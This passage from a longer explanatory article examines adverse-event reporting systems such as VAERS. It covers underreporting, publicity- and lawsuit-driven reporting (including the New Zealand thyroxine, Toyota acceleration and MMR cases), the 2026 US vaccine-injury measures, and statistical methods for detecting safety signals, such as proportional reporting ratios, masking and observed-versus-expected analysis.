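García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. In 56, health professionals did not know what to report or how, or believed that only serious reactions needed reporting. Lack of time or motivation came up in 55. In 29, professionals were reluctant to report a mere suspicion, sometimes for fear of looking foolish, and in 22 they thought it nearly impossible to be sure that a particular drug had caused the reaction. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 19, and on average about a fifth of respondents mentioned it.

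These figures probably understate the lack of interest, because people who ignore a questionnaire about reporting may well ignore the reporting form too. Survey response rates were as low as 16% in one study, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not answer.

Doctors' reasons for not reporting help to explain why reporting rates differ so much between harms. In research that Aung and colleagues cite, the reasons physicians gave for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (76%), that it was too trivial (71%) and that they were unsure of the cause (66%). They were most likely to report a serious and previously unknown reaction to a new drug. That suits a system meant to give early warning, but it means that reports of a side effect can fall once it is well known, even if just as many patients suffer from it. Doubt about the cause also stops many reports,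 although MHRA tells people to report despite it. Lack of time may be easier to address, and *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US government plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects of vaccines.

There is less research on patients. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found 13 studies, and in ten of them patients did not recognise the reaction or did not know they could report it. Others thought reporting was the doctor's job, or stopped taking the medicine. Three studies found that people with more education were more likely to report, so a side effect that mainly affects poorer patients may be harder to see in the reports.

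Car owners presumably have similar reasons for staying silent, but there does not seem to be a comparable estimate of how many never complain to NHTSA. An owner whose dealer fixes a fault for free has little reason to also complain to the government. Researchers could estimate the share who complain much as they do for vaccines, by taking every car that dealers had repaired under warranty for a particular fault and checking how many of the owners had also complained. The result would apply only to that fault, and it would miss owners who never had it repaired. Without such a study, we can learn little about the number of defective cars on the road from the roughly 76,000 complaints NHTSA receives a year.

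### Where "fewer than 1%" comes from

Opponents of vaccination often cite a lower reporting rate than any in the table above. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, is among those who have cited a 2010 report for the claim that fewer than 1% of adverse reactions reach VAERS. *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (ESP:VAERS)* (Lazarus and Klompas, 2010) is the final report on a government grant to Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a Massachusetts health insurer, though people often call it a Harvard study.

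Lazarus and Klompas's team wrote software to monitor the electronic records of a large group of medical practices around Boston. For 30 days after each vaccination, it looked for new diagnoses, test results and prescriptions that might point to a reaction. Between June 2006 and October 2009, 376,452 people received 1.4 million doses, and the software flagged 35,570 "possible reactions", about 2.6% of doses. Nobody established how many of these the vaccines had caused. The software was meant to alert the patient's doctor, who would decide whether to send a report. The team would then run a randomised trial and compare the results with VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Neither happened, because the CDC was reorganising and its staff stopped responding.

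So the team never measured a reporting rate. The sentence "fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported" appears in a background paragraph, without a source or calculation. The sentence before it gives rates for drugs that differ by severity, with fewer than 0.3% of all adverse drug events reaching the FDA but 1% to 13% of serious ones. According to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *RFK Jr. disparages existing vaccine safety monitoring systems*, one of the researchers has since explained that most of the unreported reactions are too mild to be worth reporting. That would fit the 1995 figure for rashes after MMR.

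A later version of the software did run in an Ohio hospital system. *Advanced Clinical Decision Support for Vaccine Adverse Event Detection and Reporting* (Baker, Kaelber and colleagues, 2015) found that VAERS had received three reports from 274,080 vaccinations before the software was introduced, and 32 from 91,622 in the eight months after. If those 32 reports covered every adverse event, about 3% of events would have been reported earlier. The critics are right that doctors leave a great many events unreported, and some of the new reports were of seizures and other significant problems.

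But the same trial shows that the software's flags can't be counted as injuries. It sent doctors 1,385 alerts. They answered 209 and judged 193 of those (92%) unrelated to the vaccine. They confirmed the other 16, and the software sent another 16 reports automatically because the doctor had already recorded a reaction to the vaccine. Those were mostly fevers, rashes and possible allergic reactions.

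### One multiplier for every harm

In December 2021, an Instagram post listed 19,532 deaths reported to VAERS after COVID-19 vaccination and added that only 1% of deaths are reported, "according to Harvard study". PolitiFact looked for such a study and could not find one. A 1% reporting rate would imply nearly two million deaths. IBTimes UK's *Did 3.9 Million Americans Really Die From Covid Vaccines* (2026) describes Senator Ron Johnson's claim in May 2026 that the vaccines may have killed 3.9 million people, which is 39,000 reports multiplied by 100. Fewer than 3.9 million Americans die from all causes in a year. Death certificates cover practically every death in the country, so a toll that large would be obvious without VAERS.

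The 1% figure, whatever its origin, covers all reactions, most of them mild. People are far more likely to report a death than a mild reaction. Health workers also had a legal duty to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination, even if they didn't think the vaccine was the cause.

Even with the correct reporting rate for deaths, the calculation would not show how many deaths, if any, the vaccines caused, because it would also multiply the coincidental deaths.

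Treating the reports as complete is also a mistake. Dividing the number of reports of anaphylaxis after MMR by the number of doses gives about a quarter of the risk estimated from the Datalink. Uneven reporting can also distort comparisons between products. VAERS received eight times as many reports of anaphylaxis per dose for the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine as for seasonal flu vaccine, but the pandemic vaccine's rate in the Datalink was only about 1.4 times as high, so most of the apparent difference came from reporting.

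A careful estimate would use a reporting rate measured for a similar harm, product and period, and would account for the uncertainty in that rate. Miller and colleagues' reporting rates for serious vaccine reactions range from 12% to 76%. With 100 genuine reports from a million doses, those rates would imply a risk between one in 1,200 and one in 7,600 doses. That range excludes both camp A's one in 1,000 and camp B's one in 10,000, but the highest risk in it is still more than six times the lowest. Narrowing it would take a study of the particular harm in dispute.

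## Checking whether publicity, lawsuits or payment produced the reports

An estimate of the reporting rate that was right last year can be wrong this year, because people report more when something prompts them to. A television programme about a drug, a lawyer's advertisement, payment for filling in the form or a new legal duty to report can each increase the number of reports even if the number of injuries stays the same. This is called *stimulated reporting*.

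Some of the extra reports describe real harms that would otherwise have gone unreported, and these bring the count closer to the truth. Others describe unrelated illnesses that patients connected with the product only after seeing the news. Publicity can also make people feel ill, because patients who expect a side effect often get it, even from a dummy pill. Doctors call this the nocebo effect.

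A surge in reports after publicity is weak evidence for or against harm, since a harmless product might have drawn the same surge. Before treating a rise as evidence of more harm, people should check whether publicity seems to have caused it.

| Check | If more people are being harmed | If something is prompting more reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reports rise with sales or doses, or after a change in the product | Reports jump after a broadcast, recall or new rule, while use is steady |
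| Who filed | The mix of reporters stays about the same | One group, such as lawyers or patients, supplies most of the rise |
| Age of the events | Most events are recent | Many events happened years earlier |
| Comparable products | Only the suspect product rises | Similar products rise too, unless the publicity named only one |

The 2018 jump in German drug reports shows how the first two checks work. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall et al., 2021) found that reports about children nearly doubled that year, although prescriptions per young person had grown by only about 8% since 2004. Reports from patients and relatives grew faster than those from health professionals (2.4-fold versus 1.8-fold). Both results fit the change in reporting rules better than a sudden rise in harm.

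None of these checks can show that a product is safe, because a real defect can attract publicity, which can then prompt thousands of poor reports. It helps to look separately at the reports that arrived before the first news story, since the story cannot have caused them.

### New Zealand's thyroxine tablets

Thyroxine is a hormone that people take, usually for life, when their thyroid gland makes too little of it. In 2007 about 70,000 New Zealanders took it, nearly all of them as Eltroxin, the only brand the government paid for. That year the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the inactive ingredients. The tablets changed from yellow to white. The amount of hormone stayed the same, and tests found that the body absorbed the new tablets much as it had the old ones.

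In the *BMJ* in 2009, Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie described what followed. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from thyroxine in the 30 years before the change. In the next 18 months it received more than 1,400, roughly a 2,000-fold rise in the yearly rate. Patients complained of weight gain, tiredness, headaches, sore eyes and aching joints.

Reports about the new tablets rose steeply when newspapers and television covered the story in 2008, although patients had been switching to the tablets for months. The regions with the heaviest coverage also had the highest reporting rates. Faasse and colleagues later compared reports from the month before and the month after television bulletins about the tablets. Symptoms named in the bulletins became more common in the reports, while other symptoms mostly did not. A fault in the tablets was a reasonable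 first guess, because the reports had followed a change in the product, but a chemical fault would not explain why the increase was mostly limited to symptoms named on the news.

Reports could not be compared with those for similar products, since almost everybody took the same brand. The old reporting rate was not a reliable baseline either, because 14 reports in 30 years is implausibly few for a drug with tens of thousands of users. Part of the surge probably came from patients who had always had such symptoms and now had something to blame. Tiredness and weight gain are also symptoms of an underactive thyroid when the dose is too low.

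A minority of patients may still have absorbed the new tablet a little differently and needed a new dose. A blood test can identify them by showing whether they are getting enough hormone, which the number of reports cannot do. The 1,400 reports also represent only 2% of the people taking the drug. The government later began to pay for other brands, so unhappy patients could switch even though the dispute was unresolved.

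### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three relatives. One of them had called 911 from the car, and television stations played the recording nationwide. Investigators found that a floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled about 3.8 million cars over their floor mats that autumn, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 because the pedals could stick.

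By mid-February 2010, NHTSA had received allegations of 34 deaths since 2000 from sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Thirteen of those deaths were reported in the three weeks after the January recall, and they came from crashes between 2005 and 2010. The total reached 52 by early March and 89 by late May. Toyotas cannot have become several times as deadly in three months, and many of the crashes were years old, so the count rose almost entirely because more people were reporting. Some of the late reports could still have been accurate. A family who had never understood why a car crashed in 2006 had good reason to write to NHTSA when they heard about the recall.

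By August 2010 the allegations covered 75 fatal crashes, but investigators had verified a mechanical cause in only one, the crash near San Diego. They had also read the data recorders of 58 crashed cars whose drivers reported sudden acceleration. In 35 of them, the recorder showed that nobody had pressed the brake. Many of these drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake.

By then the argument was mostly about electronics. Toyota had replaced the cable between pedal and engine with sensors and software, and critics suspected that the software could open the throttle by itself. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers tested cars and components, exposed them to electromagnetic interference and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. In their report, published in February 2011, they identified no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide and make a car race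 away. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, announced that "the verdict is in". But the engineers had written that they could not prove a system this complicated free of faults, and that failing to find a cause did not rule the system out.

That gap mattered in court. In September 2007, two years before the publicity, a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout had crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent many months studying Toyota's source code. Barr testified that a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that some of the safeguards would fail with it. Barr also said NASA had believed this model's memory had a form of error protection that it lacked. Toyota replied that nobody had shown such a failure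 in a car on the road. The jury awarded $3 million against Toyota, which settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Earlier that month, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in another fatal crash.

So both sides could point to an official finding. People who trusted NHTSA had the NASA report and the data recorders, while its doubters had Barr's testimony, the Oklahoma verdict and, from 2014, Toyota's admission that it had misled the public about the mats and the sticking pedals, for which it paid $1.2 billion. That admission concerned the mechanical faults, which nobody disputed by then, but it gave people a reason to doubt what the company said about its software too.

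The complaints helped start the Toyota inquiry but could do little to settle it. Most of them arrived after the recalls, so their number mainly reflected publicity, and a driver's account of a car surging forward is equally consistent with a software fault and a foot on the wrong pedal. NHTSA had looked into acceleration complaints about Toyotas several times since 2003, and the insurer State Farm later said that it had warned the agency about a rise in claims in 2004. Those early warnings cannot have come from the 2009 news coverage, and they were a better reason to investigate than the 89 alleged deaths.

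### Autism reports and lawsuits

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper suggesting that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. It described 12 children, and the journal retracted it in 2010. In *Claims of vaccine side effects in VAERS can offer insight*, Motta and Stecuła describe their finding that VAERS, the American reporting system, received about 70 more MMR reports a month after the paper came out than expected from the earlier trend. Reports about other childhood vaccines did not rise in the same way, and MMR reports rose in step with negative news coverage of the vaccine.

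Reports about other vaccines did not rise, which rules out a general change such as doctors becoming keener to report everything. But a dangerous MMR vaccine and a frightening story about it would both raise reports for MMR alone. The timing points to publicity, because American children had been receiving MMR since the 1970s. If the vaccine caused autism, it had been doing so for decades, and there was no reason for injuries to jump when a British journal published a paper. Motta and Stecuła did not count autism reports separately. Their figure covers every kind of report about MMR, including fevers and sore arms, and it shows how worried people were about the vaccine. They suggest using VAERS to track this worry, as a sort of daily opinion poll.

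Lawsuits also led to reports. In *Pediatrics* in 2006, Michael Goodman and James Nordin described a previously unreported rise in VAERS reports connected with litigation. In the most recent years they studied, litigation accounted for most of the reports that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and for many of the reports of autism. The timing fits events in the federal court that handles vaccine injury claims, which set up a joint proceeding for autism cases in 2002. More than 5,000 families eventually joined it, and the test cases failed in 2009 and 2010.

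A parent with a pending claim has an obvious reason to report the injury. American claims of this kind go first to a government compensation programme, which has awarded roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988, an average of about $400,000 per claim (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Most of the parents sincerely believed that a vaccine had injured their child, but their reports reached VAERS because of the lawsuit, and a child with the same symptoms and no lawyer would usually not have been reported.

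The lawsuits also distorted research comparing vaccines. Mark and David Geier, who often testified for or advised families making claims, published studies that used VAERS to compare vaccines with and without thimerosal, and concluded that thimerosal was linked to autism. Comparing two products normally helps because most faults in the reporting system affect both. But the lawsuits were about thimerosal, so they added reports only for the vaccines that contained it. If lawyers filed 50 extra reports about one vaccine and none about the other, and each would otherwise have had 25, the first would seem three times as dangerous even if the risks were equal.

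Publicity about the reporting system itself can have a similar effect. Motta and Stecuła counted 3,254 stories that mentioned VAERS in right-leaning American outlets in the months after December 2020, compared with 459 in mainstream national outlets, and Google searches for VAERS rose until August 2021. Many people therefore learned that they could report a vaccine injury at the same time as they learned that others were doing so. AI incident logs built from news articles have this problem to a greater degree, since an incident without coverage usually isn't logged.

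### The American changes of October 2026

The next push for reports to VAERS will come from the government. On 8 October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced several measures on vaccine injuries. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, proposes to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. Electronic health records will have to include health problems related to vaccines. CDC is updating VAERS so that people can file reports from a phone. The National Institutes of Health has also opened a clinic to treat and study patients who report problems after vaccination.

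The argument for the package is that harms are under-reported, which most of its critics accept. Many health workers give lack of time as a reason for not reporting, and a payment and a shorter form directly address that. More complete reports would also help staff notice rare harms sooner. Kennedy presented the measures as a refusal to "dismiss or gaslight" patients.

In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, physician Jake Scott agrees that VAERS receives reports of only a fraction of events and welcomes the easier form. But Scott objects to the payment and the clinic, arguing that they collect people's beliefs about what caused an illness without checking them, and will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured. CDC already warns that reports rise and fall with media attention.

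Scott is probably right about the count. When the Ohio hospital system described earlier gave its doctors software that prompted them to report, reports per vaccination rose about thirtyfold within eight months, and nobody suggests that the vaccines had become thirty times as dangerous. The claim that nobody will check is less certain, at least for the payment. The closest match to that payment in Medicare's plans is a new billing code that CMS proposed in July. AAFP's *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) describes a code for diagnosing and treating the adverse effects of vaccines, billed in 15-minute units. To bill for it, a doctor must document how the illness relates in time to the vaccination and carry out an assessment to rule out other causes. VAERS reports do not currently require such an assessment.

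But that condition relies on an assessment by the doctor who gets paid. Coincidental illnesses after vaccination are also most common in older patients. Suppose 30 million older people get a flu vaccine and 1% of people their age have a stroke each year. About 25,000 of them will have a stroke within 30 days of the injection by chance alone. If doctors now report one in 1,000 of those strokes, VAERS gets 25 reports. If a payment persuades them to report one in 100, it gets about 250, a tenfold rise with no change in the risk.

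### What to fix before the counts change

The new reports could still be useful if analysts can tell how much of any rise comes from the package. They need a baseline for that, and it should end before October 2026 because the announcement was itself publicity. If CMS kept the billing code in the final fee schedule it issued on 4 November, doctors can start using it on 1 January 2027.

The baseline should give the monthly number of people reported for each vaccine and type of illness, along with the patients' ages, who filed the reports and how many doses were given. It should count people rather than reports because VAERS began publishing follow-up reports as separate entries in 2025. Cases should be dated by when the illness began. If the package only prompts families to report old illnesses, the additions will be spread over past years when charted by date of illness, but will appear as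 a spike in 2027 when charted by filing date.

Each new report should be labeled by whether it came through the paid visit, the health record, the phone form or the clinic. Analysts could then check whether reports through the older routes have risen. This check is imperfect because some doctors who would have reported anyway will now use the paid route. Medicare's age limit offers a second check. Most Americans join at 65, and people of 66 have much the same health as people of 63. If reports jumped only for the older group, in the month the payment began, that would suggest the payment caused the rise. This second check will be weaker if private insurers adopt the code too.

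The most important thing to measure is the share of cases reported before and after the change, for a few harms that doctors can diagnose reliably. For example, VAERS received reports of about a quarter of anaphylaxis cases after MMR, so even perfect reporting of genuine cases could raise the number of reports only about fourfold. If reports doubled and the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink stayed the same, people would be reporting about half of cases, and the risk would be unchanged. If reports rose tenfold, better reporting of genuine cases could not explain the whole rise, so either the vaccine had changed or many of the reports were mistaken. The existing estimate of the share reported is based on too few patients for this purpose, so the study would have to pool several vaccines or several years.

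The package will change what doctors enter in the health records behind the Datalink. If a new box for vaccine injuries starts to affect the diagnoses that researchers count, the Datalink's counts will rise along with the reports they are meant to check. Researchers should therefore base the comparison on events that doctors record for other reasons, such as a hospital admission with a confirmed test result, and define those events before the new rules take effect.

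Most of these figures can be calculated later from stored data, but HHS and its critics would need to agree to their own tests before the first paid reports arrive. Each would need to write down how many reports they expect in 2027 if the risk stays the same, and how large a rise in the independent count would persuade them that the risk has risen. Otherwise, supporters of the package can attribute any increase to doctors reporting injuries they used to ignore, and opponents can attribute it to the fee.

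## Turning report counts into signals and rates

Even a count that publicity or payment hasn't inflated needs a comparison. McCormick (2026), in *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*, describes an analysis of 529 VAERS reports of hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, filed since 1990. Hepatitis B vaccines appeared in these reports 267 times, about twice as often as COVID-19 vaccines. Hepatitis B vaccines may sometimes inflame the liver, or they may appear more often only because Americans of all ages have received them for decades. The researchers could not tell which, because VAERS does not record how many doses were given.

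If analysts do not know the exposure, they can compare the mix of reports about one product with the mix for other products. If they know the exposure and how often the illness occurs without the product, they can compare the number of reports with the number expected by chance.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts call the first approach disproportionality analysis. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced its simplest measure, using the Yellow Card database. The measure needs four numbers, which an imaginary drug can illustrate.

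| | Reports naming the event | Reports naming other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The event makes up 5% of the drug's reports and 1% of the reports for other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. If the event had made up 1% of this drug's reports too, there would have been four such reports instead of 20.

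Evans and colleagues treated a drug and event pair as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more occurs by chance a little less than one time in 20. The imaginary drug's chi-squared is about 63. Researchers still use these thresholds, sometimes with additions. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, also corrects for the number of pairs tested, because a database with thousands of drugs and events will produce many signals by chance.

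When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 new drugs with heavy reporting, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method picks up real ones. Another 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The exercise could not show how many side effects the method had missed.

The PRR's great advantage is that a low reporting rate often cancels out. If people reported half as many of the drug's reactions of every kind, the drug would have 200 reports, ten naming the event, and the PRR would still be 5. But for the same reason, the PRR does not measure risk. A drug twice as dangerous in every respect would have 800 reports, 40 naming the event, and its PRR would also be 5.

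The cancelling fails when something, such as a news story about a side effect, changes the reporting of one event for one drug. If publicity triples the 20 reports and affects nothing else, the event makes up 60 of 440 reports and the PRR rises to about 13.6, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. A surge of unrelated reports has the opposite effect. If 700 people write in because they dislike the colour of a new tablet, the event's share falls to 20 in 1,100, the PRR falls to 1.8 and the signal disappears.

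A high PRR is therefore a reason to investigate further. The European Medicines Agency calls it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". In *What VAERS Can and Can't Do*, Ellenberg compares these methods to pulling clumps out of a haystack and then looking for needles in the clumps.

### What shrinkage adds when there are few reports

The PRR is unstable when the numbers are small. Suppose a rarely used drug has only five reports, and one of them names an event that makes up 0.2% of other drugs' reports. We would expect 0.01 reports of that event, so a single report gives a ratio of 100. Requiring at least three cases excludes this example, but three reports where we expected 0.03 would still pass with the same ratio of 100.

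Bayesian methods start from a prior that most drugs have nothing to do with most events, and it takes a fair number of cases to move the estimate far from that prior. The simplest version adds half a case to both the observed and the expected number. The single patient's ratio then drops from 100 to about 2.9 (1.5 divided by 0.51), while the ratio for the drug with 20 reports drops only from 5 to about 4.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The FDA uses a more elaborate version, developed by the statistician William DuMouchel, which uses the whole database to determine how strongly to shrink each ratio. The official reason for preferring this to the PRR, quoted in a letter from the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson (2023), was to reduce false signals.

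With shrinkage, a real side effect needs more cases before it stands out. Shrinkage also protects only against chance, so the shrunken ratio in the earlier example would still be above 12 after the publicity.

### Masking

The other weak point is the comparison group. Suppose two new vaccines each have 1,000 reports, 50 of which name myocarditis, and all the older vaccines together have 1,000, ten of which name it. Compared with the older vaccines, each new one has a PRR of 5. Compared with everything else in the database, including the other new vaccine, each has a PRR of only 1.7, because the comparison group now has 60 myocarditis reports out of 2,000. Both PRRs fall below the signal threshold of 2 because both vaccines cause the same harm, an effect called masking.

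Masking was a danger in 2021, when most reports to VAERS concerned COVID-19 vaccines, and it has since become the subject of a political dispute. *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the Republican majority on a Senate subcommittee. In 2021 Ana Szarfman, an FDA medical officer who had helped build the agency's data-mining system, told senior officials about a method that corrected for masking. One of her analyses found 49 cases of "extreme masking", including about 25 signals that the FDA had not detected, among them sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial muscles. Peter Marks, then the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, warned that her work could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric". Officials eventually told Szarfman to stop sending analyses.

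In testimony titled *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*, Wiseman (2026), a critic of the agencies, quotes a 2023 FDA email that gives the FDA's side. According to the email, staff had known about masking before the pandemic but did not want to adopt "a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation. They kept the method they used for all vaccines and acknowledged the limitation in some of their papers.

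Johnson's side has the stronger technical argument. Masking can hide a real side effect, the FDA knew this, and it could have run a second analysis alongside the first without anyone having to trust the second. Correcting for masking removes one reason for a low ratio, but publicity and coincidence still affect the corrected figure, so the 25 signals were not necessarily injuries.

According to Wiseman, a 2022 reanalysis by researchers including DuMouchel and Szarfman found that removing masking would have produced a myocarditis signal for Moderna's vaccine by 18 February 2021 and for Pfizer's by about 28 May. US officials announced a myocarditis signal on 27 May, so the correction could have brought a warning about Moderna's vaccine about three months earlier, but no earlier warning about Pfizer's. Lowering the threshold as well would have moved Pfizer's date to 5 March, but it would also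 have raised more false alarms about other illnesses.

CDC had a simpler remedy in the PRRs it calculated for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines combined, compared with vaccines for other diseases. Wiseman accepts that this comparison largely avoids masking, but he complains that officials thought the figures redundant and seem to have made little use of them.

### Observed against expected

When analysts know the exposure, they no longer need other products as a yardstick. They can work out how many cases would have occurred by coincidence:

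expected cases = doses × background rate per week × weeks of follow-up

For cars, with or without a driver, miles take the place of doses.

The best-known recent use of this method is the study of myocarditis after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) covered 354 million doses given to 192 million people between December 2020 and August 2021. VAERS had received 1,991 reports of myocarditis. CDC staff reviewed these reports, with medical records where available, and counted a case only if the patient had new symptoms, abnormal heart tests and no other identifiable cause. They accepted 1,626, rejected 208 and had too little information to judge 157.

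Oster and colleagues estimated the background rate by counting people admitted to hospital with myocarditis in insurance claims from 2017 to 2019. They compared the two rates for each age group and sex. The table shows some of the results for the week after a second Pfizer dose, with the ratio added.

| Group | Reported cases per million doses | Expected cases per million doses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
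| Boys 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Boys 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.34 | 79 |
| Men 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.76 | 30 |
| Men 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.63 | 11 |
| Men 50–64 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Girls 12–15 | 6.4 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Women 18–24 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 11 |
| Women 50–64 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The reports exceeded the background rate many times over, and that rate already allows for young men being more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine. A group with a higher ratio of reported to expected cases can still have fewer extra cases per dose. The ratio was higher in girls of 12 to 15 than in men of 18 to 24, so coincidence is at least as poor an explanation for the girls' cases. But there were about six extra reported cases per million doses in the girls, compared with about 51 in the men.

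Splitting the figures by age mattered because older people, who were vaccinated first, had rates close to normal. Oster and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody noticed the problem until months after the vaccines came into use.

Coronavirus infections, which also cause myocarditis, would not explain the pattern of reports, even though the background rate from 2017 to 2019 does not include them. Half of the patients who fell ill after a second dose did so within two days, and boys of 12 to 15 had ten times as many reported cases per million second doses as per million first doses. Infections would not cluster just after a second injection, and they are no more likely after a second dose than after a first.

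### Where the reporting rate comes back in

Comparing observed with expected cases does not avoid the problem of unreported harms. The expected figure covers every case that would occur, but the observed figure covers only those that somebody reported, so dividing one by the other assumes that people reported every case.

For men aged 50 to 64, the vaccine's apparent effect depends on what share of cases we assume was reported. They had 0.68 reported cases per million doses, slightly below the expected 0.77. If every case was reported, the vaccine added none, but if only half were, the true rate was about 1.4 per million, nearly twice the expected rate.

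The assumption matters much less for boys. CDC had checked the cases, so publicity could have led people to report more real cases but could not have created false ones. Any unreported cases would make the true rate higher. Subtracting the expected cases from the reported ones therefore gives a minimum rate of extra cases, but the count alone can't give a maximum. For boys aged 12 to 15, the minimum is about 70 extra cases per million second doses, or one in 14,000.

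The method reveals little when the expected number is large, as it is for deaths. In his opening statement, Senator Johnson (2026) contrasted the VAERS totals for COVID-19 vaccines with those for the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the government withdrew after about 25 to 30 deaths and more than 500 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome is rare enough for 500 cases to stand out, but nearly 1% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so roughly 60,000 deaths would occur by coincidence within a week of 354 million doses. The number of coincidental deaths may be lower, since people close to death often skip vaccination, or higher, since older people received more of the doses. Johnson cited 39,000 reports of death, fewer than the 60,000 expected within a week, even though the reports cover several years and deaths at any interval after a dose. The comparison therefore cannot show whether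 the vaccines caused none of the reported deaths or many of them.

### What active surveillance found

The upper limit on the myocarditis rate had to come from medical records. In *Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination Among Children and Younger Adults*, Goddard, Hanson and colleagues (2022) searched the Vaccine Safety Datalink for people aged 5 to 39 who had gone to an emergency department or hospital with myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), and doctors then checked each record.

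In the week after a second Pfizer dose, the Datalink rate was 150.5 cases per million doses in boys aged 12 to 15 and 137.1 in boys aged 16 and 17. Dividing the VAERS rates by these suggests that VAERS received reports of about 47% and 77% of cases. The true shares may be higher because the Datalink figures include pericarditis and the VAERS figures exclude most of it. The estimates are also rough because the Datalink rates are based on only 31 and 14 patients.

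We can also use the records to test whether people simply noticed myocarditis more readily when it began soon after an injection. Goddard and colleagues searched for cases up to 98 days after the first two doses and verified 224. If the timing had nothing to do with the vaccine, about 18 should have fallen in the first eight days, but 137 did. Doctors who had heard about the problem may still have tested more young men with chest pain in that first week, and Goddard and colleagues warn that the rates from before the pandemic may be too low because doctors missed cases then. But missed cases could explain the result for boys of 12 to 15 only if doctors had missed more than 99 in every 100 before the pandemic.

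Goddard and colleagues had no unvaccinated comparison group and did not claim to have proved cause. The National Academies report *Myocarditis, Pericarditis, and COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) weighed all the evidence, including laboratory work on how the heart becomes inflamed, and concluded that both mRNA vaccines cause myocarditis. It could not reach a conclusion either way about pericarditis without myocarditis. Whether the vaccine killed a particular patient with myocarditis still depends on the details of the case.

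### What opposed camps can take from each calculation

Suppose camp A thinks a harm follows one dose in 1,000, camp B thinks it follows one in 10,000, and the PRR is 5. The formula doesn't include the number of doses, so the PRR can't be used to decide which rate is right. Both camps could still take it as a reason to study the illness properly, provided that most of the reports came in before the publicity. A low PRR should not reassure camp A much, because of masking. David Menschik, who wrote most of the FDA's weekly data-mining alerts, warned colleagues against reading too much into the absence of an alert.

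Comparing observed and expected counts is more useful to them. Suppose there are 100 verified cases after a million doses, and only five would have been expected without the vaccine. Anyone who thought all the cases were coincidences has to abandon that view, because the vaccine appears to have harmed at least one person in about 10,500. Camps A and B already accepted that much, so their views won't change until somebody measures the reporting rate.

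For myocarditis, the Datalink provides a check on VAERS, and the result contradicts the extreme position on each side. The Datalink recorded 31 cases among the 206,000 boys aged 12 to 15 who had a second Pfizer dose. If VAERS had received fewer than 1% of the cases in boys of that age, as critics of the system often assume, the true rate would have been more than 7,000 per million second doses, and the Datalink would have contained over 1,400 cases. If the vaccine had caused no myocarditis, the background rate implies that even one case would have been unlikely.

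## Judging reported cases one by one

Researchers can use health records to show that the mRNA vaccines cause myocarditis, but not to determine whether a vaccine killed a particular child. For that, a reviewer has to read the child's file and weigh the vaccine against other possible causes of the death. Drug safety specialists call this case review, or causality assessment. Many people find it more convincing than a ratio because it deals with actual patients, but the result depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement.

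### The WHO-UMC categories

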